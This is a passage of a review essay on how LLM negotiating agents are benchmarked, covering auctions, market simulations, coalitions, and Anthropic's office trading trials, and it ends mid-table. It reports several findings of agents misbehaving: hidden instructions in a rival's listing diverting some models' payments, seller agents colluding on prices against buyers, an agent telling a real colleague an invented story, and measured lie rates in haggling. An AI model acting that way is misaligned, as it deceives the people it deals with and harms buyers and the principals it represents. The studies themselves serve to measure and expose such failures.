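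A possible reason is that knowing what the other side wants isn't enough. Tabacof and Joglekar cite work by Cosentino and colleagues, who found that language models could accurately infer the other side's preferences but failed to use that knowledge to make trades in which they got something in return for each concession.

Extra terms don't always cause large losses. In the supply-chain game of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents lost less than 5% of the possible joint surplus before counting the cost of delay, but quantity was the only non-price term and the agents had all the formulas. The difficulty seems to come from several terms whose value to the other side is hidden.

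Terms can also specify what happens if something goes wrong after the deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests this with ContractSim, in which two agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then must carry it out despite chance events. With little or no randomness, the agents wrote contracts that benefited both sides and that they could fulfil. In one highly unpredictable environment, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the language models. Some agents also broke their contracts, and making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't stop them.

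## What changes when several buyers or sellers compete?

A rival buyer or seller changes what each party can get elsewhere, which can matter as much as bargaining skill. In theory, a seller earns more from a plain auction between two bidders than from the best possible negotiation with one of them. But language-model agents often use competition poorly. Many accept the first offer, or sell to one buyer when another could have paid more.

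### What a second bidder is worth

Suppose the bicycle seller is talking to the buyer with a $100 limit when a second buyer arrives who would pay $80. This raises the lowest price the seller should accept from $60 to $80, just as the shop's offer of $70 raised it earlier. The seller then gets at least half of the $40 surplus without having to argue for it.

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer compared the value of competition with the value of bargaining power in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (1996). In a simple case, a seller has an item that costs nothing to supply, and the most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A seller who sets a fixed price p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The seller does best with a price of 1/2, earning 1/4 on average. No other way of selling to this buyer earns more on average if the buyer bargains as well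 as possible.

Now let two such buyers bid their true limits in a second-price auction with no minimum price. The winner pays the lower of the two limits. That price is above x only if both limits are, which has probability (1 − x)². The average price is therefore

∫ (1 − x)² dx from 0 to 1 = 1/3.

On a scale from $0 to $100, a second bidder raises the seller's average income from $25 to $33.33, even though the seller in the auction makes no decisions. A seller who faces one buyer and always asks for $80 instead of $50 earns $16 on average instead of $25. So adding a second bidder helps the seller here about as much as avoiding a serious pricing mistake. Bulow and Klemperer proved a similar result for larger numbers of bidders under certain conditions, including that bidders don't collude.

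A test with one buyer and one seller therefore leaves out competition, which can be as important as the skill the test measures. Numeric auction benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues criticised as too simple, do include competition. But in an auction, the auctioneer has already gathered the bidders, and the rules determine the winner. In most markets, an agent has to find possible trading partners, choose which ones to spend time on, and decide when to stop looking.

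### Opposite results from two versions of one benchmark

In the first version of *AgenticPay*, scores were higher in tasks with more traders. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 83.4 with one buyer and one seller and 89.8 with several of each. The other four models' averages rose by 5 to about 14 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents with more potential partners find a compatible one more easily, and that having alternatives encourages reasonable offers.

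Their detailed results give some reason to doubt that competition was the cause. When several sellers compete for one buyer, the buyer should get a better price. But in single-product tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's buyer score fell from 62.5 with one seller to 61.0 with several, and its seller score fell from 77.2 with one buyer to 76.2 with several. GPT-5.2's buyer score also fell, from 59.4 with one seller to 57.6 with several. With only 13 or 14 tasks in each arrangement, these small changes could be chance, but they give no sign that agents used rivals to get better terms.

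The scoring formula may even have discouraged sellers from using one buyer to get a higher price from another, because it rewarded prices in the middle of the bargaining range. A bicycle seller who uses the $80 buyer to get $90 from the $100 buyer has negotiated well, but would lose points for a price far from $80.

The trend reversed in the November revision, where the average score across the five models fell from 36.4 in two-party tasks to 30.7 in markets with several buyers and sellers. One open model's score fell by 11.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute these drops to weak strategic reasoning in competitive markets.

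Part of the fall could come from the new scoring, which compares a deal with the most that any buyer and seller in the market could have gained together. Suppose the bicycle sells to the $80 buyer for $70 in round four. If that buyer and the seller were the only traders, they would split the full $20 evenly and score 97.0. With the $100 buyer also in the market, the same deal achieves half of the possible $40 and scores 38.8.

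The lower score is reasonable because the bicycle went to a buyer who valued it less. But the error was in matching, and the two who traded may have bargained well. A deal can also score low when nobody has made a mistake. If a second seller with a minimum of $65 supplies the $80 buyer while the first seller supplies the $100 buyer, no other pairing would create more total surplus. Yet the second pair can reach at most $15 of the $40 maximum, or 37.5%.

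Mismatching alone could explain the whole fall, with agents bargaining equally well in both settings, if the pairs that traded had a little under a fifth less to gain than the best pair. This rough estimate assumes that every task ended with an evenly split deal in round four, so that scores of 36.4 and 30.7 would correspond to 47% and 38% of the maximum surplus. Real results include failed and lopsided deals, so the estimate is only an illustration. Counting how often the best-matched pair traded would help to separate poor matching from poor bargaining.

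So much else changed between the versions that their opposite trends are weak evidence about the effect of competition, and neither is a good basis for predicting how an agent would do in a market with many buyers or sellers.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market that also tests how agents find a trading partner. Each customer's agent searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

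A restaurant customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. For a customer who wants an $11 plate of flautas and live music, the right order is worth $22. The customer gains $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without music. The agent may have to ask a restaurant about its amenities and prices, so conversation can help it avoid a bad purchase.

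When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Ordinary keyword search lowered the gains, but the commercial models still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu and ignoring amenities.

Giving agents more choice made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses wasn't associated with better results.

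The order in which proposals arrived strongly affected which one the models chose. Every model chose the first proposal most of the time, in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it for some types of business. At the low end, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make a proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models.

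An agent that takes the first acceptable offer gives up most of the benefit of competition. If three suitable restaurants set their prices independently between $8 and $12, then on average the first to reply will charge $10 and the cheapest will charge $9. Businesses also have less reason to cut prices if the fastest reply wins. A sealed-bid auction avoids this problem by opening all the bids together.

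The drop in gains with longer search results is better evidence of harm to customers than these choice rates, because a customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good offers. Bansal and colleagues think the preference for early proposals contributed to the drop, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first.

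Rivals can also try to mislead a customer's agent about each other. In one test, a restaurant's description contained a fake emergency notice that its competitors had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak or were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to this and other manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results may not hold for current models.

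### Choosing which buyer to pursue

A seller with several interested buyers has to divide its time between them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, from July 2026, tests this with three buyers in private chats. The seller can send up to three messages to each buyer, but only seven in total. The buyers' budgets are 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. The seller doesn't know which buyer has which budget, and all three open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first offers reveal very little.

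The researchers trained an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as the seller. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price, with zero for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost. The table compares it with four untrained sellers on products not in its training data.

| Seller | Buyers contacted | Deal rate | Share of gap captured in completed deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
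| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, trained | 2.47 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 2.39 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 2.94 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 1.74 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 2.20 | 63.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 contacted almost every buyer but sold to the richest one less often than without reasoning. Contacting more buyers therefore didn't help unless the seller also worked out who could pay most. When the untrained models didn't sell to the richest buyer, they usually sold to the one with the middle budget.

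One product, a stroller caddy, cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the full list price. One raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The other two had budgets of $25.83 and $17.64. In a separate negotiation over the same product, the untrained Qwen3 spoke to only one buyer and sold for $19, a profit of $0.25. It never contacted a buyer who could have paid $40.11.

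An auction is a useful baseline for these results. If the trained seller's three buyers had bid their full budgets in a second-price auction, the caddy would have sold for $25.83, which is 44% of the way from cost to list price. The trained seller reached 85%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning averaged 12% across all products, counting failed deals as zero, though this average is only loosely comparable because costs vary between products. Still, a firm might earn more on goods like this one by auctioning them than by letting an untrained agent haggle.

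The same example suggests that choosing the wrong buyer was only part of the problem. Even the middle buyer could have paid enough for the seller to capture 44% of the gap, but GPT-5.1 averaged 18% in completed deals. The untrained models also accepted low prices from the buyers they chose, a weakness that a two-party test could have revealed.

The trained model's lead was smaller in a second test with five buyers, nine messages and no control over opening offers. Counting failed deals as zero, it captured 54% of the gap, compared with 40% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning. GPT-5.1 closed more deals (95.1% against 70.7%) but at lower prices. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 63.7% of the time, so finding that buyer was much easier. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 contacted an average of 1.11 buyers, yet 69.1% of its deals were with the richest one, almost the same as the trained model's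 70.7%. The skill needed in a multi-buyer test therefore depends heavily on what buyers reveal in their first offers.

The trained model also had an advantage in the three-buyer test because it had been trained against the same buyer model, which the others had not encountered before.

### People, language models and a calculating program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people with software in a three-player trading game without conversation. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns proposing a swap, three times each, and either of the others can accept. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

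Suppose a player who values blue chips at $0.90 offers one green chip for one blue chip. The proposer would gain $0.40, and another player who values blue at $0.20 would gain $0.30. Asking for two blue chips instead would raise the proposer's gain to $1.30 and lower the other player's to $0.10. A third player who values blue at $0.30 would accept the first proposal but refuse the second. A greedy proposal needs only one player to accept it, so it is less risky when there are more players.

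The researchers had 216 people play and paid them according to their gains. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program then played from the same starting positions. The program tracked which values the other players could have, given the trades they had accepted and refused, and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

With three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Bayesian program achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours.

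People and GPT-4o played very differently despite their similar totals. GPT-4o made generous proposals that other copies of it usually accepted. People proposed more even trades and were refused more often. The Bayesian program asked for the most and had many of its proposals refused, but still created the most value. These differences appeared without any text, so a test limited to structured offers can reveal more about bargaining style than its final score does.

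But every group contained only one kind of player, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would keep its 62% among people, or whether the Bayesian program would take advantage of GPT-4o's generosity. There was also no two-player version to measure the third player's effect against. Both language models date from 2024, so the comparison with people is out of date.

### Coalitions and hostile parties

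With three or more parties, some can make a deal that leaves others out. Suppose three firms can share $90 as soon as any two of them agree on how to divide it. Under any division, the two firms with the smallest shares get at most $60 between them, so both could do better by splitting the whole $90 themselves. Since every division is open to such a counterproposal, the result depends on who approaches whom and which promises they believe. This can't happen between two parties, because neither can make a deal without the other.

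LLM-Deliberation, which Abdelnabi and colleagues released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2024, was an early test of language models in multi-party negotiation. Six parties discuss a proposed development project, and each has secret scores for the possible terms and a minimum total score it will accept. A deal needs the support of most parties, including every party with a veto, so the others can sometimes go ahead without one that holds out.

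Abdelnabi and colleagues also instructed some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. In a two-party test, a saboteur can only prevent a deal or make it worse for one opponent. Among six parties, it can also turn the others against each other or push them toward a deal that harms a chosen victim. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study is more useful today for its design than as a measure of ability.

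### When rivals stop competing

The benefit of a second bidder disappears if the bidders cooperate. In the example from Bulow and Klemperer, if one bidder agreed to bid zero, the other would win the item for nothing, and the seller's average income would fall from $33.33 to zero.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether sellers' agents would cooperate against buyers. Five sellers supplied metal that cost them $80 per lot, and five buyers valued each lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could name one price. Trades were matched as in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, at the midpoint of bid and ask. Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price. GPT-4.1 played all ten roles in 20 sessions, and in half of them the sellers could send each other one message per round.

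With messages, the sellers' private reasoning contained more plans to coordinate. Their asking prices became more alike and on average stayed above $90. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the effect on trade prices is uncertain.

The sellers didn't profit from coordinating. Together they averaged $451 per session with messages and $613 without. Since the average price was higher with messages, they must have sold less. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot gives roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. By the same rough method, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to about $410. Both sides therefore seem to have lost, mainly because fewer trades happened. However, the profit figure without messages is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from $385 to $919.

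Instructions had a stronger effect on price than messages did. When the chief executive threatened in a note to shut down agents that didn't keep healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to about $96. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the sellers' messages lowered prices on its own, but made almost no difference when the sellers were also under pressure from the chief executive.

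Collusion between sellers can't occur in a test with one buyer and one seller. A bidding game's records can reveal it through high asking prices and missing trades, but the problem can stay hidden if the game doesn't let rivals exchange messages. The sellers who couldn't message each other still showed some interest in cooperating, but after the first ten rounds their asking prices were no longer above the competitive level.

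## How do agents do when they bargain for real people?

In the tests described so far, an agent starts with an exact description of what its principal wants. For example, the bicycle buyer's agent has a $100 limit in its prompt, and the scoring uses the same number. Real buyers may never have worked out a limit, and an agent that has to infer one from a short conversation can get it wrong.

Suppose the agent concludes that the buyer's limit is $80, when the buyer would pay $100. If the seller won't go below $85, the agent walks away from a deal worth $15 to the buyer. If the agent concludes that the limit is $120, it may agree to $110. The buyer then loses $10, but scoring based on the agent's number counts this as a $10 gain.

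Liu and colleagues' complaint of February 2026 doesn't mention that an agent has to find out what its principal wants. In their account, the agent knows its own reservation price, which is hidden only from the other side. A benchmark could therefore correct all four omissions and still skip this step. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues leave richer ways of eliciting preferences to future work. Anthropic has run two trials in which agents do have to find out what their principals want.

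### A week of trading in one office

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded with the others in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. Once trading started, nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

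The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. They had no fixed protocol for making offers, so they had to find partners, propose prices and reach agreement in ordinary language. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

This market was one of four that ran at the same time with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets, an Opus-only one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't find out which until they had completed a survey.

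People were randomly assigned a model, so differences in their goods or bargaining instructions are unlikely to explain the results. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
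| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the price differences are about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. In the real market, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. With that many trades, having the weaker agent would cost a participant about $14, not counting any deals the agent failed to make.

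Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have found better opportunities. The prices also don't show whether Opus created more value. The two extra deals per person could be new trades or trades that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

Anthropic compares its findings on how a model's size affects its negotiating ability with those of Zhu, Sun, Nian, South, Pentland and Pei (2025), a different team from the one behind *PieArena*. The findings agree, which is useful because most other studies of agents bargaining with each other have used imaginary goods or items from a database.

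### What the principals noticed

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey also asked people to rank their overall results in the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their result with Opus, and 11 preferred the one with Haiku. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Even if 61% of all such users preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would include 20 or more of them only about one time in six. So the survey is good evidence that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but it doesn't do much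 to show that people were indifferent to it.

The participants could also compare results from all four markets, while an ordinary customer would see only one and be even less likely to notice that a better agent could have got a better price.

Some people may have had good reasons not to rank their results by price. One participant asked for an agent that would seem nice and not like a haggler, because the other traders were coworkers. An agent that followed this instruction might serve its principal better despite getting a worse price, but a benchmark that scores only surplus would give it a lower score.

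Other mistakes don't affect the price. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one they already owned. A price-based score would count this as a normal purchase, or as a good one if the snowboard was cheap. Another agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The story would be harmless in a simulated test, but here the agent told a real colleague something false in its principal's name.

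The sample was favourable to the agents. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues using money the company had given them. Of these participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but that figure may not apply to the general public. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones have replaced them.

### Learning what people like to read

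Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then met on a trading floor, where they pitched books, haggled and made swaps. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Each person also ranked ten books, and researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the people they represented, or about 27 of the 45 pairs, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. This is a Kendall rank correlation of 0.22.

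Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but that accuracy still allows many bad trades. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each predicts that its principal will prefer the other book. If each is right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, the swap benefits both people about 37% of the time (0.61²) and leaves both worse off about 15% of the time (0.39²). In the remaining 48% of cases, one gains and the other loses.

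Two agents that accept only swaps that benefit their principals would never make these mistakes if they knew the principals' exact values. They would therefore get full marks on a test that supplies those values, even though without them, in this example, their trades help both principals little more than a third of the time. Better bargaining wouldn't fix this, because both agents already get the trade they want.

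In the trial, Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. This is the most direct evidence that tests in which agents already know the preferences miss a large source of failure.

This finding may not apply equally to all purchases. Taste in books is hard to describe in five minutes, and a swap without money leaves less to bargain over. Somebody who wants a particular phone for at most $400 can say so in one sentence, and the result then depends much more on haggling. The participants were again Anthropic employees, who may be better than most people at telling a language model what they want.

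### Do instructions matter more than the model?

Project Deal also tested whether it helps to tell an agent to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive tactics, such as one who wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Their items sold for about $6 more on average, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for those prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid $0.56 more than others, also well within the range of chance.

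Instructions may still help despite these results. The p-value for buyers was 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so a saving as large as the $2.45 from having Opus is still possible. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The book trial was a better test because researchers could change the agents' instructions. They reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This finding applies only to the instructions it tried, which may have varied less than those the public would write.

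An experiment on bargaining over a used car produced almost the opposite result. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for two agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and the other to sell one. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each buyer and seller had $4,000 to divide. People earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of surplus their agents won, averaged over the two, so an even split in both roles would earn them $2. They could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

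Everybody had the same goal and the same outside options, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. But outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Some of this variation came from randomness in the model, since even identical instructions can lead to different prices. To separate this randomness from the effect of the instructions, the researchers paired agents with different opponents and found that results depended systematically on who had written the instructions.

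The characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents weren't given this information. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so people who haggle well in person may not be good at instructing an agent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of economic inequality. They also report that using better models didn't make much difference.

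Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are somewhat in tension with this work. Different instructions may partly explain this. In the car experiment, people wrote a whole strategy, which could include an opening price and rules for making concessions. In Project Deal, Claude turned a short interview into a prompt and may have filled in whatever strategy the person had left out. As in the car experiment, people wrote the prompts themselves in the MIT competition, where cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan.

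The disagreement matters to anyone choosing an agent from a leaderboard, because benchmarks usually give every model the same professionally written instructions. The leaderboard is useful even to people who write poor prompts if results depend mostly on the model. But if results depend mostly on who writes the prompt, a skilled person with a middling model could do better than an unskilled person with the best one.

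People can also keep some control instead of writing instructions and waiting for the result. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out that studies of delegated negotiation have largely ignored this choice. In Project Deal, asking the person the agent represented before each purchase would probably have prevented the second snowboard, but it would also have meant more interruptions and slower trading.

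### Business students against GPT-5

A simulated opponent may be easier or harder to bargain with than a person. The chip-trading game described earlier compared people and models in separate groups, but Zhu and colleagues had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 in two exercises. The students played assigned roles with assigned values, so the exercises test whether a model can bargain against people, but not whether it can learn what the person it represents wants.

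In the first exercise, GPT-5 and students negotiated the price of a property. In the 68 sessions used for the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took the rest. In about half of the sessions, software helped GPT-5 by tracking the state of the talks and planning its tactics, but GPT-5 also beat the students without this help. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage could have come from the role. Comparing its share with that of student buyers facing student sellers in the same exercise would have shown how much.

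The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. The students took 53.8% and GPT-5, with the extra software, took 46.2%, but the difference is not statistically significant in a sample of 40 sessions. Roles were balanced in this exercise, and the lack of balance was the main weakness of the first.

GPT-5's lead on price disappeared when the contract had more terms. But the students had also been coached on this type of negotiation immediately beforehand, and they did it as a take-home assignment instead of in class. The coaching, the setting or the change of roles could each account for some of the difference, so this is not a clear example of a simple test giving the wrong impression.

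Zhu and colleagues also compared pairs of students with pairs of identical models negotiating a similar job offer. The 23 student pairs achieved 87.4% of the possible joint surplus on average. Without extra software, GPT-5 pairs achieved 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80.0%. The software raised Claude's figure to 90.3%, so much of its shortfall came from how it approached the task rather than from a fixed limit on its ability.

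All the students came from one business school. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found trained students comparable to professional negotiators, but most consumers lack that training and might do worse against an agent. Students bargaining for course credit and a lottery entry also have less at stake than someone negotiating a real salary.

### Behaviour that a deal doesn't reveal

Two agents can get equally good deals in ways that the people they represent would judge very differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore also recorded how models behaved when they negotiated with each other. They used language models to judge the transcripts for lies and for the reputation each agent would have earned, and checked these judgments against human ones.

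When an agent's lie rate exceeded its opponent's by one standard deviation, its share of the surplus was 1.9 percentage points higher on average. A similar advantage in reputation was associated with a share 1.8 points lower. These correlations don't prove that lying caused the gain. But someone who expects to deal with the same supplier again could reasonably prefer a more honest agent that wins a smaller share.

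Models lied more when only price was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations with several terms and 46.8% in price haggling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling relies on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes. A price-only test in which models exchange text may therefore overstate how much a model would lie in a more varied negotiation.

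Some agents were also bad at arithmetic. GPT-5.2 got all its calculations right and GPT-5 got 99.6% right, but Grok 3 got only 15.3% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. The last two still got middling results as negotiators, so a principal who looked only at their deals would have no reason to distrust their calculations.

Most models almost always avoided deals worse than their outside options, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did so only 95.0% of the time. A 5% failure rate would be serious for a person the agent was bargaining for.

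Format errors can be less serious. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs were valid, but the invalid ones were often correct answers with an added explanation. A person would hardly mind the explanation, but software that processes orders automatically might reject the output.

### Whether simple scores predict results for principals

None of these trials shows that a model's score on a simple test predicts how well it will serve the person it bargains for, because none ranked several models both on such a test and in bargaining for real people.

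*PieArena* comes closest to showing that agents' results against each other predict their results against people. GPT-5 was the clear leader when models haggled with each other over a single price, and it also did well against students in price bargaining. But both tests were about price, and GPT-5 was the only model that faced the students, so it is unknown whether the models ranked below it would have done worse against people.

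In Project Deal, the larger of two models got better prices, as one would expect from earlier simulations. This is weak evidence that simulations predict real bargaining, because a random guess would put two models in the right order half the time. It is also unclear which outcome a test should predict, since Opus users got clearly better prices but weren't clearly more satisfied when surveyed.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in both Project Deal and *PieArena*'s comparison with student pairs. It did worse than the students on the simulated job offer, but the employees in Project Deal were broadly satisfied with how their agents represented them. These results are compatible because the employees were judging trades of cheap household goods and had no human negotiator to compare their agents with.

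## What would a fuller evaluation include?

A fuller evaluation could start from a small numeric game and add hidden limits, conversation over many rounds, non-price terms and rival parties. Testing every combination of these features would show which ones change an agent's score and which change the ranking of agents.

### Sixteen versions of one sale

In the simplest version, the agent under test is selling a bicycle, has a minimum of $60, and names one price. A program plays the buyer and accepts any price up to its limit, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If the agent can see the limit and the limit is at least $60, it should ask for exactly that amount. If it can't see the limit, a price p sells with probability (100 − p)/100, so the agent's average gain is (p − 60)(100 − p)/100, which is highest at $80.

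The next version adds a second buyer with a limit from the same range, and the seller names one price, p, for both. With hidden limits, the bicycle sells unless both limits are below p. The average gain is now (p − 60)(1 − (p/100)²), which is highest at about $81.10.

| Buyers' limits | Number of buyers | Best price to ask | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
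| Visible | One | The buyer's limit | 40% | $8.00 |
| Visible | Two | The higher limit | 64% | $13.87 |
| Hidden | One | $80.00 | 20% | $4.00 |
| Hidden | Two | $81.10 | 34% | $7.22 |

Even a perfect seller earns different amounts in the four conditions, so a researcher should score each agent against the best possible result in its own condition. For example, an agent that asks $90 from a single buyer whose limit is hidden earns $3 on average, or 75% of the $4 maximum.

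The other two features work as in earlier examples. With non-price terms, the seller offers a contract that also covers delivery and returns. With conversation, both sides can send messages and make counteroffers for up to ten rounds. Each of the four features is either on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 conditions. A feature's overall effect is the average score in the eight conditions with it minus the average in the eight without it.

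The design also shows whether one feature changes the effect of another. Erdogan and colleagues found that longer talks helped GPT-5.1 much more when values were hidden. A test that added only one feature at a time to the simplest game would miss this.

When several features of a market change together, it is easy to credit the wrong one for a difference in results. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) presents AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. One is a plain market with a single product. The other eight all allow deception, and some add a monopoly seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Each of these setups has a version with one product and another with several.

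Oh and colleagues write that allowing deception raised the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points over the plain market. But in their detailed results, the average deal rate is 78.4% in the plain market, 78.6% in the deceptive market with one product, and 89.2% in the deceptive market with several. The 10.62 points are the difference between the two deceptive markets, so they reflect the extra products, not the deception. AgoraBench lacks a plain market with several products, which would have made this mistake easier to spot.

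Its monopoly results are a better comparison because only the presence of a monopoly changes. Adding one lowered the deal rate by 3.3 points with one product and by 8.8 points with several, which suggests that monopoly and the number of products also interact.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* is the closest precedent for the 16-condition design. Liang and Xu crossed two levels of demand, two choices of who goes first and four combinations of patience. They ran each of the 16 conditions 15 times per model, which let them estimate how much each factor mattered. Model capability accounted for about 66% of the variation in joint surplus that the design could explain, and patience for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided it.

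The design proposed here treats repeated rounds and free text as one feature, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a condition with repeated offers but no messages, as Liang and Xu did, would solve this. Making free text a fifth feature would be more thorough but would double the number of conditions to 32.

### What to keep from the simple games

The numeric conditions have an exact best answer, which makes mistakes easy to identify. If a seller asks for $60 when it can see that the buyer's limit is $100, the cause can't be poor inference about the buyer. If it answers correctly when the limit is visible but asks for $60 when the limit is hidden, it probably has trouble reasoning under uncertainty.

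Simple games also take little compute. The 9,840 negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took 31,592 rounds, while the same number of take-it-or-leave-it offers would need only one response each from the model under test. They are easy to repeat too, because the buyer's program always responds to the same price in the same way.

Conversation makes the best achievable result harder to calculate exactly, because what an agent should say depends on how the other side will interpret it. One solution, used in *TERMS-Bench*, is to keep a program as the opponent and use a language model only for its wording. The researcher can then still calculate the best result against that program.

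### Seven measures

No single number can describe how well an agent negotiates. The first four measures in this table require only the deal and the parties' limits, while the last three require a record of what the agent said or what its principal wanted.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Breaches of limits | Share of negotiations in which the agent agrees to a deal worse than its principal's reservation price |
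| Own surplus | The principal's average gain, counting failed deals as zero |
| Joint surplus | Both sides' combined gain, as a share of the most that any deal could have produced |
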